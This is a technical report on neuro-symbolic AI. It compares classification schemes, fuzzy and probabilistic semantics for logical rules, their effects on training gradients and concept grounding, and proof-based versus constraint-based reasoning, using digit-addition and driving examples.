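# Logic-based and neural architectures for combining learning and reasoning: how they differ, and which differences keep learned concepts interpretable and correctly grounded

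## The parts of a neuro-symbolic system and how such systems are classified

Neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic methods, which apply fixed rules to explicit statements. The symbolic knowledge in such a system is written in a form people can read, usually logical rules. Sarker, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, traced the idea to a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. Mainstream interest is recent. They found 43 research papers on the subject at five leading AI conferences between 2011 and 2020, and 40 of these dated from 2017 or later.

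Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks with logical rules in the hope of keeping the advantages of both. Networks cope with raw, noisy data such as photographs. Rules encode human expertise, and a person can check step by step whether a conclusion follows from them. Whether a system keeps both advantages depends largely on how the network and the rules are connected.

### Networks, rules and the concepts between them

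A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes numbers as input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and outputs other numbers, such as ten scores for the digits 0 to 9. Training starts from more or less random weights and repeatedly changes them a little in the direction that reduces the error on a set of examples. The network thus learns from data how to tell a 4 from a 9, without a programmer writing down how to do it. The drawback, as Sarker and colleagues point out, is that the information is spread across many weights and activations, and a person who looks at them cannot readily tell what they represent.

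Logical rules have the opposite profile. Marra, Dumančić and colleagues (2021), in *From Statistical Relational to Neural Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, build their account on clauses, which have the form

h₁ ∨ … ∨ hₖ ← b₁ ∧ … ∧ bₙ

In words: if all the conditions b on the right hold, then at least one of the conclusions h on the left holds. A clause with exactly one conclusion is a definite clause, the ordinary if-then rule. A clause with one conclusion and no conditions is a fact. A shortened version of their example has two facts and three rules:

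```
burglary.
hears_alarm_mary.
alarm ← burglary.
alarm ← earthquake.
calls_mary ← alarm, hears_alarm_mary.
```

It follows from these five lines that the alarm goes off and that Mary calls. In technical terms, the lines entail both statements. A set of clauses entails a statement when the statement is true in every situation where all the clauses are true. Here, `calls_mary` is true in every situation where the five lines are true. The lines don't entail that there was an earthquake or that there wasn't, since they are compatible with either.

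First-order logic allows clauses to contain variables, so the single clause `mortal(X) ← human(X)` covers every human. In propositional logic, every statement is an indivisible unit such as `mortal_socrates`, so Socrates and Aristotle each need their own clause.

A traffic rule refers to pedestrians, but a camera produces pixels, and nobody can specify by hand which arrangements of pixels amount to a pedestrian. Designers therefore put named variables, called concepts, between the raw input and the answer, and write the rules over those variables. Examples of concepts are "red light" and "this digit is a 4".

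Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe the resulting design as two modules in sequence. The first is the concept extractor, normally a neural network, which takes an input x and returns a probability distribution over the concepts, p(C | x). The second is the inference layer, which computes p(Y | C; K) to derive the answer Y from the concepts, using background knowledge K (the rules the designer supplied). Systems vary considerably in how they build the two modules, and some hardly separate them, but the scheme fits most systems relevant here.

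Named concepts not only make the rules writable but can also be read by a person. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) regard neuro-symbolic models as typically interpretable by design, provided that the symbolic reasoning stays within bounded complexity and that the network and the rules attach the same meaning to the symbols. A user can then trace a prediction to the symbols behind it, correct a wrong symbol and obtain a better prediction. They add that this trace is faithful to the symbolic computation but does not show how the network arrived at its symbols. Marconato and colleagues also list reuse as a benefit of named concepts. An extractor that recognises pedestrians for one set of traffic rules should also work for another.

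The condition about shared meaning is the one most likely to fail, because of how designers train these systems. Labelling concepts takes a lot of work, since someone has to mark every traffic light and every person on the road in each image, whereas the final answer, such as whether the driver stopped, is often easy to obtain. In most cases, therefore, only the answers are labelled. The training procedure compares the system's answer with the labelled one and uses the rules to work out how the concept extractor should change. The concepts are latent variables, which the model has to infer because the data don't record them.

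### Two running examples

The standard test case in the field is the addition of two handwritten digits. It uses MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of digits, 28 pixels by 28. The input is a pair of images, the concepts are the two digits, and the answer is their sum. Robin Manhaeve and colleagues introduced the task in *DeepProbLog* (2018), together with a programming language of the same name that lets a logic program call a neural network. The background knowledge takes one line. The longer version of that work, *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), spells it out, and in the notation of the alarm example it amounts to this:

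```
addition(A, B, Total) ← digit(A, M), digit(B, N), Total = M + N.
```

`A` and `B` stand for the images, and `M` and `N` for the digits in them. The network computes the predicate `digit` by classifying an image as one of the numbers 0 to 9. The rest of the line is ordinary logic programming. A training example consists of two images and a number, such as an image of a 4, an image of a 5 and the label 9. The data doesn't record which digit either image shows.

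Some labels reveal more about the digits than others. A sum of 0 or 18 leaves only one possible pair, while a sum of 9 leaves ten, from 0 and 9 to 9 and 0. The network has to learn to read digits by combining many of these partial clues. If it succeeds, the same classifier also works for longer numbers, because the multi-digit version of the program calls the same `digit` predicate on each image in a list and changes only the arithmetic.

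The other example is a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. Marconato and colleagues take it from BDD-OIA, a dataset of dashcam images, in a simplified version with three yes-or-no concepts: green light, red light and pedestrian. The answer Y is whether the car may proceed, and the background knowledge is

K = (pedestrian ∨ red light) ⇔ ¬Y

The car stops exactly when at least one of the two conditions on the left holds. In the illustration, the extractor takes an image and returns probabilities of 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for a green light. The inference layer combines these numbers with the rule, and the likely result is "stop". The designer's choice of logic determines how the layer weighs the 0.9 and the 0.2.

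Here too, the label carries less information than the concepts would. Three yes-or-no concepts allow eight combinations, and six of them require the car to stop. An image labelled "stop" may show a pedestrian, a red light, or both. Only "proceed" determines both concepts, because it rules out a pedestrian and a red light. Neither label gives information about the green light, which is not part of the rule.

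### The symbol grounding problem

A program that applies the driving rule treats `red_light` as a bare token, so renaming it `c2` throughout leaves every derivation valid. The connection between the token and actual red lights in front of the car has to come from outside the logic. How to establish that connection is the symbol grounding problem, a term that Marconato and colleagues take from Harnad (1990). They describe it as the problem of connecting low-level perceptual data to abstract concepts. Grounding here means the link between a symbol and what it stands for in the input, and it is correct if the symbol is true exactly when its intended referent is present.

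In a conventional logic program, the meaning of a symbol is rarely in doubt, because a programmer who writes `burglary` as a fact has already decided from observation that a burglary happened. In a neuro-symbolic system, a neural network supplies the facts, and it was trained only on the final answers. Marconato and colleagues think that people still assume that a symbol means what its name suggests. But the network may have learned a different meaning, so the system can reach correct answers using wrongly grounded concepts, a failure that Marconato and colleagues call a reasoning shortcut.

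While others regard grounding as the weak point of neural networks, *Neurosymbolic AI* (d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, 2020) counts it among their strengths, arguing that a network's concepts rest on feature vectors computed from real data. These vectors do tie a concept to something in the image, but they cannot be used to determine whether that something is what the concept's name refers to.

Harnad's sense of "grounding" is the one that matters for whether a concept is right, but the word has other meanings. Logicians "ground" a clause when they replace its variables with particular objects, so that `mortal(X) ← human(X)` becomes `mortal(socrates) ← human(socrates)`. In the Logic Tensor Networks system, grounding is a mapping from symbols to vectors and functions.

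### Kautz's six types

The best-known way of sorting neuro-symbolic systems comes from the computer scientist Henry Kautz, who presented it in a lecture at the AAAI conference in 2020. His notation indicates which component contains or feeds the other. Accounts of the lecture differ on whether it had five types or six, but six has become the usual number:

1. *Symbolic Neuro symbolic.* Symbols go in and symbols come out, and all the processing between them is neural. Machine translation is an example.
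2. *Symbolic[Neuro].* A symbolic program calls a network as a subroutine. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is a tree search of this kind, with networks to guide it.
3. *Neuro | Symbolic.* A network converts raw input into symbols, and a separate reasoner takes over from there. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb place DeepProbLog here.
4. *Neuro: Symbolic → Neuro.* Symbolic knowledge goes into the training of an otherwise ordinary network, as with networks that learn symbolic mathematics from worked examples.
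5. *Neuro_Symbolic.* Rules become part of the network's own numerical machinery. Logic Tensor Networks, which turn rules into a penalty during training, are the usual example.
6. *Neuro[Symbolic].* A symbolic reasoner operates inside a neural engine. In 2020 d'Avila Garcez and Lamb knew of no full-fledged system of this type. A more recent survey, *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Cybersecurity* (2025), associates it with language models that call formal reasoning tools.

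The scheme is good at separating systems by how their components are connected. A type 3 system has a boundary that symbols cross, where an auditor could in principle inspect them, whereas a type 1 system has no such boundary.

The categories can be hard to apply. When Sarker and colleagues sorted 43 papers into the five categories they had taken from the lecture, they found the descriptions ambiguous and the sorting difficult. Two papers each fit two categories, and none fit the category for reasoning inside a neural engine. Logical Neural Networks, in which each neuron corresponds to an element of a formula, are also hard to place. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb put them in type 4, while *Neuro Symbolic Taxonomies*, a set of lecture slides from Arizona State University, suggests they might be type 5. The slides also raise the question of whether type 6 is by definition a special case of type 3.

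Type 5 has a more consequential ambiguity. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb describe it as a soft constraint on the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. The review *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026) describes it as turning rules into templates for structures within the network. A rule in the loss influences the weights during training and may not be used afterwards, whereas a rule in the structure is still present when the system makes a prediction. An auditor would therefore need more than the label "type 5" to know which design a system uses.

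A system's type also does not indicate whether its logic uses probabilities or degrees of truth, or whether anyone has labelled its concepts.

### Seven dimensions instead of six boxes

Marra, Dumančić and colleagues described each system along seven dimensions instead of assigning it to a category. They took the dimensions from statistical relational AI, a neighbouring field that combines logic with probability, where many of the same design questions had already come up.

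Their first dimension is the style of inference. A system can use rules as steps in a proof, chaining them from known facts to a query, or as constraints, looking for assignments of true and false that satisfy all of them together. The second is syntax, which can be propositional, relational (with variables and relations but no function symbols) or fully first-order. The third is semantics, which determines whether a statement is simply true or false, true to a degree between 0 and 1, or true with some probability. The fourth is learning, which may adjust only the numbers attached to given rules or also find the rules. The fifth is whether the system represents the things it reasons about as discrete symbols, vectors or both. The sixth is how much of each parent paradigm (logic, probability, neural computation) the system keeps intact, and the seventh is the set of tasks people use it for.

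The seven dimensions separate systems that Kautz's types group together. For example, the semantic loss is a training penalty much like the one in Logic Tensor Networks, and both would count as type 5 on d'Avila Garcez and Lamb's reading. But the semantic loss uses propositional formulas and probabilities, whereas Logic Tensor Networks use first-order formulas and degrees of truth.

None of the seven dimensions covers where the reasoning happens. Marra, Dumančić and colleagues address this indirectly when they generalise about the style of inference. In their account, systems based on proofs use the proofs to build the network's architecture, while systems based on constraints turn the constraints into a loss function. This is a useful rule of thumb that explains much of the field, but it has exceptions. Abductive learning uses rules as constraints to correct the concept labels from which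 the network then learns. SATNet, a differentiable solver for logical constraints that Po-Wei Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, puts constraints into a layer of the network. A classification therefore needs to ask where the reasoning happens as a separate question.

Older dimensions can also stop being useful. Sarker and colleagues applied a 2005 scheme of eight dimensions to the same 43 papers, and all 43 fell on the same side of three of the dimensions. One of the three was whether a network imitates biological neurons, which no longer varied between the systems because the field had adopted deep learning.

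### No scheme has won

Later surveys have added more classification schemes than they have retired. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey on reasoning in large language models, sorts systems by whether the neural half helps the symbolic half, the reverse, or neither in particular. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025), in a survey also titled *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, say that the field has no clear definition and organise it by task: mining rules from data, enforcing existing rules, or synthesising programs. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Cybersecurity* cites an expansion of Kautz's types to eight and adds its own grading by depth of integration. By that grading, 77 of the 103 papers it covers genuinely integrate the two halves, and the rest are included for comparison. Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, take the number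 of competing taxonomies as a sign that none is universally accepted.

Part of the disagreement is only about terminology. In *Mapping the Neuro-Symbolic Landscape*, Fenske, Schellhorn and colleagues found the same pattern under the names "Nesting", "Hypothesis Integration" and "Interfacing". The classifications also show signs of converging. Fenske, Schellhorn and colleagues divide the ways of connecting the neural and symbolic parts into nesting, co-routines and compilation, and the predictive-maintenance review uses nested, cooperative and compiled. Their more serious criticism is that earlier surveys treat the dimensions of classification as independent when they are not. For example, a richer logical language leaves fewer practical inference methods.

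De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, note that the field has no generally accepted formal definition and propose one. They define neuro-symbolic inference as a sum over all possible assignments of values to the symbols, or an integral when the symbols are continuous. Each assignment contributes the product of a logical term, which indicates whether the assignment satisfies the formula, and a belief term, which is the weight the network gives it. Their table expresses 26 systems in this form. The definition deliberately leaves out learning, so it covers what a system computes once it has its concepts, but not how those concepts get their meaning.

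### Three questions

Three design choices matter most for judging whether a neuro-symbolic system's learned concepts can be trusted. Marconato and colleagues include all three in their list of ways these architectures differ. The first is the type of logic, which can be classical, fuzzy or probabilistic. The second is whether the system reasons through proofs or constraints. The third is where the reasoning takes place: in a separate symbolic component, in the training loss, or inside the network itself. Designers face these choices in roughly this order, and an auditor can usually identify them from the documentation. None of them is directly about whether a concept is correctly grounded, so how much each one matters for grounding is an open question.

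The table below gives the answers for six systems that recur in this report. The sources are inconsistent on a few entries. Marra, Dumančić and colleagues list DeepProbLog among the proof-based systems in their text but give it both styles in their summary table, since it first finds proofs and then computes a probability over possible situations. They class neural theorem provers, which match symbols by the similarity of their vectors, as fuzzy, whereas De Smet and De Raedt put them in a separate category, "neural". (Luc De Raedt is an author of both works.) The last column is disputed for Logic Tensor Networks. Marra, Dumančić and colleagues describe the logic as no longer used after training, while Marconato and colleagues describe a version that uses the rules again to choose the answer.

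| System | Logic | Style of reasoning | Where the reasoning takes place |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | Probabilistic, first-order | Proofs, then a probability over possible situations | Separate inference layer, in training and in use |
| Logic Tensor Networks | Fuzzy, first-order | Constraints | Training loss; in some versions also the choice of answer |
| Semantic loss | Probabilistic, propositional | Constraints | Training loss only |
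| Abductive learning | Classical | Constraints: a search for concept values that fit the rules and the answer | Separate reasoner, which corrects concept labels in training and derives the answer in use |
| Neural theorem provers | Fuzzy or "neural", relational | Proofs | Inside the network, partly on vectors |
| SATNet | Propositional, relaxed to continuous values | Constraints, learned from data | A layer inside the network |

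## Choosing the logic and its truth values

When writing background knowledge, a designer has to decide how much a rule can express and which truth values a statement can take. The choice of truth values has the larger effect on what a network learns, because it determines how the rules handle uncertain outputs from the concept extractor.

### Propositional, relational and first-order rules

Propositional logic is enough for the simplified driving task. Each of the three concepts is a single yes-or-no statement about the whole image, and the rule connects two of them to the answer. The limitation is that `pedestrian` can only mean that there is a pedestrian somewhere in view. If the car should stop only for people in its own lane, a propositional designer needs separate symbols for every person who might appear. Relational logic has variables, so one rule covers everyone:

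```
stop ← pedestrian(X), in_lane(X).
```

Digit addition shows the difference more clearly. A propositional version needs ten symbols for the left image, ten for the right, 19 for the possible sums, and a hundred rules of the form `sum_9 ← left_4, right_5`. The first-order program from DeepProbLog expresses the same addition in one line. First-order logic extends relational logic with function symbols, which build new terms from old ones. This lets a program treat a list of images as a single object, as the multi-digit version of the DeepProbLog program does.

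Variables also affect the concepts a network learns. In `digit(A, M)`, one network reads every image substituted for `A`, so it learns a single concept of "4" from both left and right images. The propositional symbols `left_4` and `right_4` are logically unrelated. Marra, Dumančić and colleagues point out, for the semantic loss, that a designer who uses propositional logic has to link images to symbols outside the logic. Marconato and colleagues warn that a system with twenty separate digit symbols might use the first ten for the right-hand image and the other ten for the left, since the sum is the same either way.

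General rules can require a lot of computation because most systems work with concrete instances. They have to ground each rule in the logician's sense, replacing its variables with objects in every possible way. A rule with d variables over b objects has bᵈ instances. In *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) trained on batches of 64 images, for which a rule about pairs of images has 4,096 instances and a rule about triples has 262,144. Small random batches keep the number down, but the truth value of the rule then varies from batch to batch. With function symbols, the set of instances can be infinite.

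Grounding turns any first-order problem over a finite set of objects into an equivalent propositional one, so propositional formulas are enough to explain the choice of truth values.

### Boolean, fuzzy and probabilistic values

Classical logic, also called Boolean logic, has two truth values, so a network output of 0.9 must be rounded to "true" before a classical rule can use it. Rounding discards the difference between 0.51 and 0.99. It also blocks the usual way of training, because a small change in the output almost never changes the rounded value and so gives no indication of which direction is better. Abductive learning avoids the problem by searching for concept values that fit the answer. Most other systems apply the rules directly to the numbers.

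Fuzzy logic gives every statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Its original purpose was to handle vague statements, such as "this person is tall", which have no sharp boundary between true and false. Each logical connective becomes a fixed arithmetic operation on the degrees a and b of its parts. Three sets of operators are standard:

| Operators | A and B | A or B | not A |
|---|---|---|---|
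| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 1 − a |
| Product | a · b | a + b − a · b | 1 − a |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(1, a + b) | 1 − a |

Probabilistic logic keeps statements strictly true or false and uses numbers for the uncertainty about which they are. It considers every possible world, meaning every complete assignment of true and false to the concepts, and gives each world ω a probability p(ω). The probability of a formula α is the total for the worlds in which α is true:

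p(α) = Σ p(ω), summed over all worlds ω that satisfy α

This calculation is called weighted model counting. A "model" here is a world that satisfies the formula, and each model is weighted by its probability. If the concepts are independent, the probability of a world is the product of the probabilities of its concepts' truth values.

In the driving example, the extractor returned 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian, and the car must stop if either is present. The Gödel operators give "stop" a value of 0.9, the product operators 0.92 and the Łukasiewicz operators 1. Weighted model counting also gives 0.92 if the two concepts are independent. The product operators match the probability whenever the concepts are independent and each occurs only once in the formula.

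All these methods agree when the inputs are exactly 0 or 1. *On the Semantic Relationship between Probabilistic Soft Logic and Markov Logic* (2016) states the general fact that, among assignments of 0 and 1, the ones that fully satisfy a fuzzy formula are exactly its classical solutions. The choice of semantics matters only when the extractor is uncertain, which it is for most of training.

### A worked example: exactly one of two concepts

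Suppose a rule requires exactly one of two concepts to be true, and the extractor returns 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B. If A and B are independent, the four possible worlds have these probabilities:

| World | Probability | Exactly one true? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | no |
| A without B | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | yes |
| B without A | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | yes |
| neither | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | no |

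Two worlds satisfy the rule, and their probabilities add up to 0.54.

Fuzzy operators work on a formula rather than on worlds. The natural formula is "(A and not B) or (B and not A)":

| Semantics | A and not B | B and not A | Exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Product | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.4896 |
| Gödel | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

The product operators give the correct probability for each case but combine the two incorrectly. Their "or" subtracts 0.42 × 0.12 = 0.0504, which would be the chance of both cases occurring together if they were independent. But the cases are mutually exclusive, because one requires A to be true and B false, and the other requires the reverse. Weighted model counting accounts for this automatically because the cases are separate worlds. The fuzzy "or" does not, because its only inputs are the numbers 0.42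 and 0.12, which don't indicate whether the cases can overlap.

The Gödel result ignores most of the information. It is found by taking the lower value within each case and then the higher of the results, which here is A's value of 0.6. The result stays at 0.6 for any value of B from 0 to 0.4, whereas the probability falls from 0.6 to 0.52 as B rises over that range.

The Łukasiewicz "or" adds its inputs, which is correct for cases that exclude each other. The error here comes from the "and", which adds up how far each part falls short of full truth and subtracts the total from 1, with a minimum of 0. A falls short by 0.4 and "not B" by 0.3, so their conjunction has a value of 0.3. In the other case the shortfalls are 0.6 and 0.7, which add up to more than 1, so the value is 0.

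The figure of 0.54 also depends on an assumption, namely that A and B are independent. If they never occur together, the probability that exactly one is true is 0.9. If B occurs only when A does, it is 0.3. Both cases are compatible with the individual probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. Each fuzzy "and" corresponds to one such assumption. The product treats its inputs as independent, the Gödel minimum gives the largest probability the conjunction could have, and the Łukasiewicz operator gives the smallest. But a fuzzy system applies the same assumption at every connective, even between two cases built from the same concepts. In a probabilistic system, the designer makes the assumption once, about the concepts, and everything else follows from it. Marra, Genevès and colleagues stress that independence is a modelling choice which designers can drop. For example, DeepProbLog programs can express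 dependent concepts through shared causes.

### Equivalent rules with different values

"A or A" means the same as "A". But if A has the value 0.9, the product operators give "A or A" a value of 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.99, and the Łukasiewicz operators give it 1. The Gödel operators give it 0.9, but they also give 0.9 to "A or not A", which should have the value 1 because it is true in every possible world.

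This also affects rules people would actually write. "Exactly one" can be phrased as "A or B, but not both", which is logically equivalent to the formula in the worked example. With the same inputs of 0.6 and 0.3, the Łukasiewicz value rises from 0.3 to 0.9 and the product value from 0.49 to 0.59, while the Gödel value stays at 0.6 and the probability at 0.54. Two designers with the same knowledge could therefore give the network different training signals by phrasing a rule differently. Equivalent formulas always have the same probability because they are true in the same worlds. *Fuzzy Logic and Probability* (2013) derives the same property inside a fuzzy logic by giving each ordinary formula a companion statement whose degree of truth is the formula's probability.

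A second defect, which Marconato and colleagues list among the drawbacks of fuzzy logic, is that for certain problems the values with the best score may not correspond to any true-or-false solution of the rules. Suppose the driving rule had a third reason to stop, a stop sign, and the extractor returned 0.34 for each of the three concepts on an image labelled "stop". The Łukasiewicz "or" adds these to get 1.02 and caps the result at 1. The rule then counts as fully satisfied, and changing the values cannot improve its score. Yet all three values are below 0.5, so rounding them to true or false leaves no reason to stop.

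*Fuzzy Propositional Formulas under the Stable Model Semantics* (2025) contains an even smaller example. Stable models are, roughly, solutions in which nothing is truer than the rules require. Classically, the formula "p or p" has one stable model, in which p is true. Under the Łukasiewicz "or", the model in which p is fully true is no longer stable, because the formula is already fully true when p is 0.5.

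### How the operators steer training

A network learns from rules through derivatives. For each concept value, the derivative shows how much a small increase would change the rule's truth value, and training adjusts the concept value accordingly. Where the derivative is zero, the network learns nothing from the rule. Van Krieken and colleagues worked out these derivatives for a large set of fuzzy operators and found that many, including some of the best known, are unsuitable for learning.

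The Łukasiewicz "and" has a derivative of zero whenever its two inputs add up to less than 1, which is half of all possible pairs. The problem is much worse for a rule that must hold for many objects, because "for all" is a long chain of "and". With n objects, only 1/n! of the possible inputs give a nonzero derivative, which is one in 120 for five objects and about one in 3.6 million for ten.

The Gödel "and" always produces a signal, but only for its lowest input. If the rule is that all ravens are black, the entire correction goes to the bird that violates the rule most. That bird may be a genuine exception, such as a raven that someone has painted red.

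The product "and" has the opposite weakness. Its derivative with respect to each input equals the other input, so the gradient is small when both inputs are low, which is when the rule most needs correcting. Taking the logarithm of the product solves this for "for all" rules. The derivative with respect to an instance's truth value x becomes 1/x, so the instances that violate the rule most receive the largest corrections.

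The choice of implication also affects the meaning of learned concepts. Under the rule "ravens are black", if the network classifies an object as a raven but not as black, training can make the rule truer by raising "black" or lowering "raven". Most objects are neither ravens nor black, so lowering "raven" is usually right. The Gödel implication never does this. Its value is 1 if the condition is no truer than the conclusion and otherwise equals the value of the conclusion, so training adjusts only the conclusion. For an object with 0.1 for "raven" and 0 for "black", it raises "black", although these values suggest that neither applies. The Reichenbach implication, 1 − a + a · c, is the product version of "not A, or C", where a and c are the truth values of the condition and conclusion. It raises the conclusion in proportion to the truth of the condition and lowers the condition in proportion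 to the falsity of the conclusion. However, training that starts from 0.6 for "raven" and 0.5 for "black" could still end at 0.3 and 1, giving "black" the maximum value without evidence that the object is black.

Van Krieken and colleagues then tested the operators on MNIST digits with labels for only 1% of the images. For the other 99%, the network had only rules, such as "if X is a zero and X and Y show the same digit, then Y is a zero". Without rules, it recognised 95.2% of the test digits. Rules with product operators throughout raised this to 96.5%, while Gödel and Łukasiewicz operators barely changed it, giving 95.3% and 94.9%. On a second set of rules, about pairs of digits that sum to 9, the Łukasiewicz operators produced no signal throughout the run.

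The choice of implication also mattered. With the other operators held fixed, the Reichenbach implication reached 96.3%, while the Gödel implication reached 90.5%, which was worse than using no rules. All of the Gödel implication's corrections were to conclusions, and only 5% of them, weighted by size, were in the right direction. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024), which revisits the same analysis, repeats the advice against using the Gödel implication and two related ones.

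The best result, 98.0%, came from a mixture of operators from different families, trained on both sets of rules. Such mixtures no longer obey the usual laws of logic, and they can be fragile. In one mixture, using the product operators for "and" and "or" cut accuracy to about 20%, although the same operators had done best when used throughout. Operators that train well may therefore not preserve the laws of logic, and in these tests only the product family did reasonably well at both.

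More recently, Takemura and Inoue (2026) found a similar pattern in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*. They trained networks on 10,000 digit-addition examples labelled only with the sums, then tested how accurately the networks recognised individual digits. This test measures how well the networks learned the concepts, not just how well they added. Averaged over ten runs, accuracy was 91.7% with the product operators, 87.5% with Łukasiewicz and 82.9% with Gödel. Takemura and Inoue attribute the Gödel result to its sparse signal. The weakness of the product "and" at low values did little harm, probably because the rules were short and the labels informative. The choice of semantics can therefore affect how well a network learns a concept even when the task is the same. However, training lasted only five passes over the data, so some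 of the gap may reflect how fast the networks learned rather than how accurate they would eventually become.

### The case for fuzzy logic and the case for probability

The main argument for fuzzy logic is speed. A fuzzy system evaluates each connective once, so the work grows in proportion to the size of the grounded rules. Naive weighted model counting enumerates every possible world, and 30 yes-or-no concepts have more than a billion. Systems such as DeepProbLog first rewrite the rules in a more compact form, but in the worst case that form is also exponentially large.

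How much faster fuzzy logic is than exact probabilistic inference depends on the rules. For a rule like the driving one, where each concept occurs once, the product operators compute the exact probability if the concepts are independent, so fuzzy logic gains no speed and loses no accuracy. Exact inference becomes slow when the same concepts recur in different parts of the rules, which is also where fuzzy values diverge from probabilities. Fuzzy rules can slow training too. In van Krieken and colleagues' experiments, they increased the training time from about 35 minutes to almost two hours.

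Continuous values also help find the best overall assignment. When statements must be strictly true or false, this is a hard combinatorial search. Probabilistic soft logic, a system that attaches weights to fuzzy rules, turns it into a smooth optimisation problem whose solution gradient methods can approximate. But Marconato and colleagues note that Logic Tensor Networks, though efficient, tend to get stuck more easily in solutions that are only locally best.

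Fuzzy logic is also the natural choice for concepts that are a matter of degree. "The road is wet" can be partly true, and a designer may want the car to slow down more the wetter the road is. Most concepts in the standard benchmarks are either true or false. An image either shows a 4 or doesn't, and a value between 0 and 1 represents the network's uncertainty. Van Krieken and colleagues acknowledge that the example they use to explain their method, classifying objects in an image as chairs or cushions, is also probabilistic in this sense. They add that applying fuzzy operators to problems that are not necessarily fuzzy is not uncommon in the field.

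For concepts that are definitely true or false, probability is the better default when the rules are small enough for exact counting. Its values don't depend on a rule's wording, and its highest-scoring assignments satisfy the rules. If exact counting takes too much computation, the product operators are the most defensible fuzzy substitute, provided the designer checks how the particular formulation behaves.

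### What a value of 0.7 means

Suppose a user inspects a system and finds that `red_light` has the value 0.7. Under Boolean semantics, the rules receive only "true", so the conclusion is the same as it would be at 0.99.

Under fuzzy semantics, a value of 0.7 for "the light is red" is a degree of truth, not the probability that the light is red. Such a degree is hard to interpret when the light is either red or not. In practice, the number often comes from a classifier trained to output probabilities and is treated as a degree of truth only when a fuzzy operator takes it as input. A user may still compare it with other values of the same concept, but the final score for "stop" is not the probability that stopping is correct.

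Under probabilistic semantics, 0.7 is the system's probability that the light is red, and it can be used in further calculations. If a pedestrian is present with probability 0.2, independently of the light, the chance of both is 0.14 and the chance of at least one is 0.76. These figures can guide a decision about risk only if the network is well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the images to which it assigns 0.7 really have the property. Marra, Genevès and colleagues point out that forcing an output to lie between 0 and 1 is not enough to give it the meaning of a probability.

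Calibration can't show which property a predicate represents, either. If the network has learned to use `red_light` for pedestrians, an output of 0.7 may be an accurate probability that someone is crossing the road.

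## Choosing how conclusions are drawn: proofs or constraints

A system can get from its concepts to an answer by using its rules as steps in a proof (proof-based reasoning) or as constraints (model-based reasoning). This choice is separate from the choice of truth values, and it affects what a person can inspect afterwards and how long the computation takes. Neither method checks what a concept refers to, although a proof can make a wrongly grounded concept easier to spot.

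### Two proofs that Mary calls

Marra, Dumančić and colleagues add probabilities to the alarm program, using the syntax of ProbLog, the language that DeepProbLog extends. Without the lines about a second listener, John, the program reads:

```
0.1::burglary.
0.05::earthquake.
0.3::hears_alarm_mary.
alarm ← burglary.
alarm ← earthquake.
calls_mary ← alarm, hears_alarm_mary.
```

Each fact has a probability of being true, and the facts are independent. In DeepProbLog, a neural network can supply these probabilities, for example by estimating the chance of a burglary from a security camera image.

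To prove `calls_mary`, the system looks for a rule with that conclusion. It finds only one, and must prove both of its conditions, `hears_alarm_mary` and `alarm`. The first is a fact. The second is the conclusion of two rules, one leading to `burglary` and the other to `earthquake`, so the query has two proofs. In both, Mary hears the alarm and calls, but a burglary sets it off in one and an earthquake in the other. The search doesn't use the facts about John because it only follows rules relevant to the query.

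The burglary proof has a probability of 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, and the earthquake proof has 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015. Adding them gives 0.045, but the correct answer is 0.0435. Both proofs hold in the worlds where a burglary and an earthquake happen and Mary hears the alarm, so the sum counts the probability of those worlds, 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.0015, twice. The product "or" from fuzzy logic gives 0.04455, which is still too high because both proofs depend on Mary hearing the alarm.

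The solution is to split the causes into two cases that exclude each other, a burglary or an earthquake without a burglary. These have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, which add up to 0.145. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.0435. A probabilistic system therefore has to find the proofs and also work out how they overlap. With many proofs, working out the overlaps can take far longer than checking any one proof.

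### Rules as weighted constraints

As a constraint, `alarm ← burglary` excludes only situations with a burglary and no alarm, so it allows an alarm that rings for no reason. A logic program rules out such an alarm by treating everything it cannot derive as false. A designer who works with constraints must exclude such cases explicitly, as the ⇔ in the driving rule does.

Constraints don't have to be absolute. In Markov logic networks, which Matthew Richardson and Pedro Domingos introduced in 2006, every rule has a weight. The probability of a possible world ω is

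p(ω) = (1/Z) · exp(Σᵢ wᵢ nᵢ(ω))

Here wᵢ is the weight of rule i, nᵢ(ω) is the number of its instances that hold in ω, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each additional violation of a rule with weight w divides a world's probability by eʷ, which is about 1.6 for a weight of 0.5 and 7.4 for a weight of 2. A rule with infinite weight is an ordinary logical constraint.

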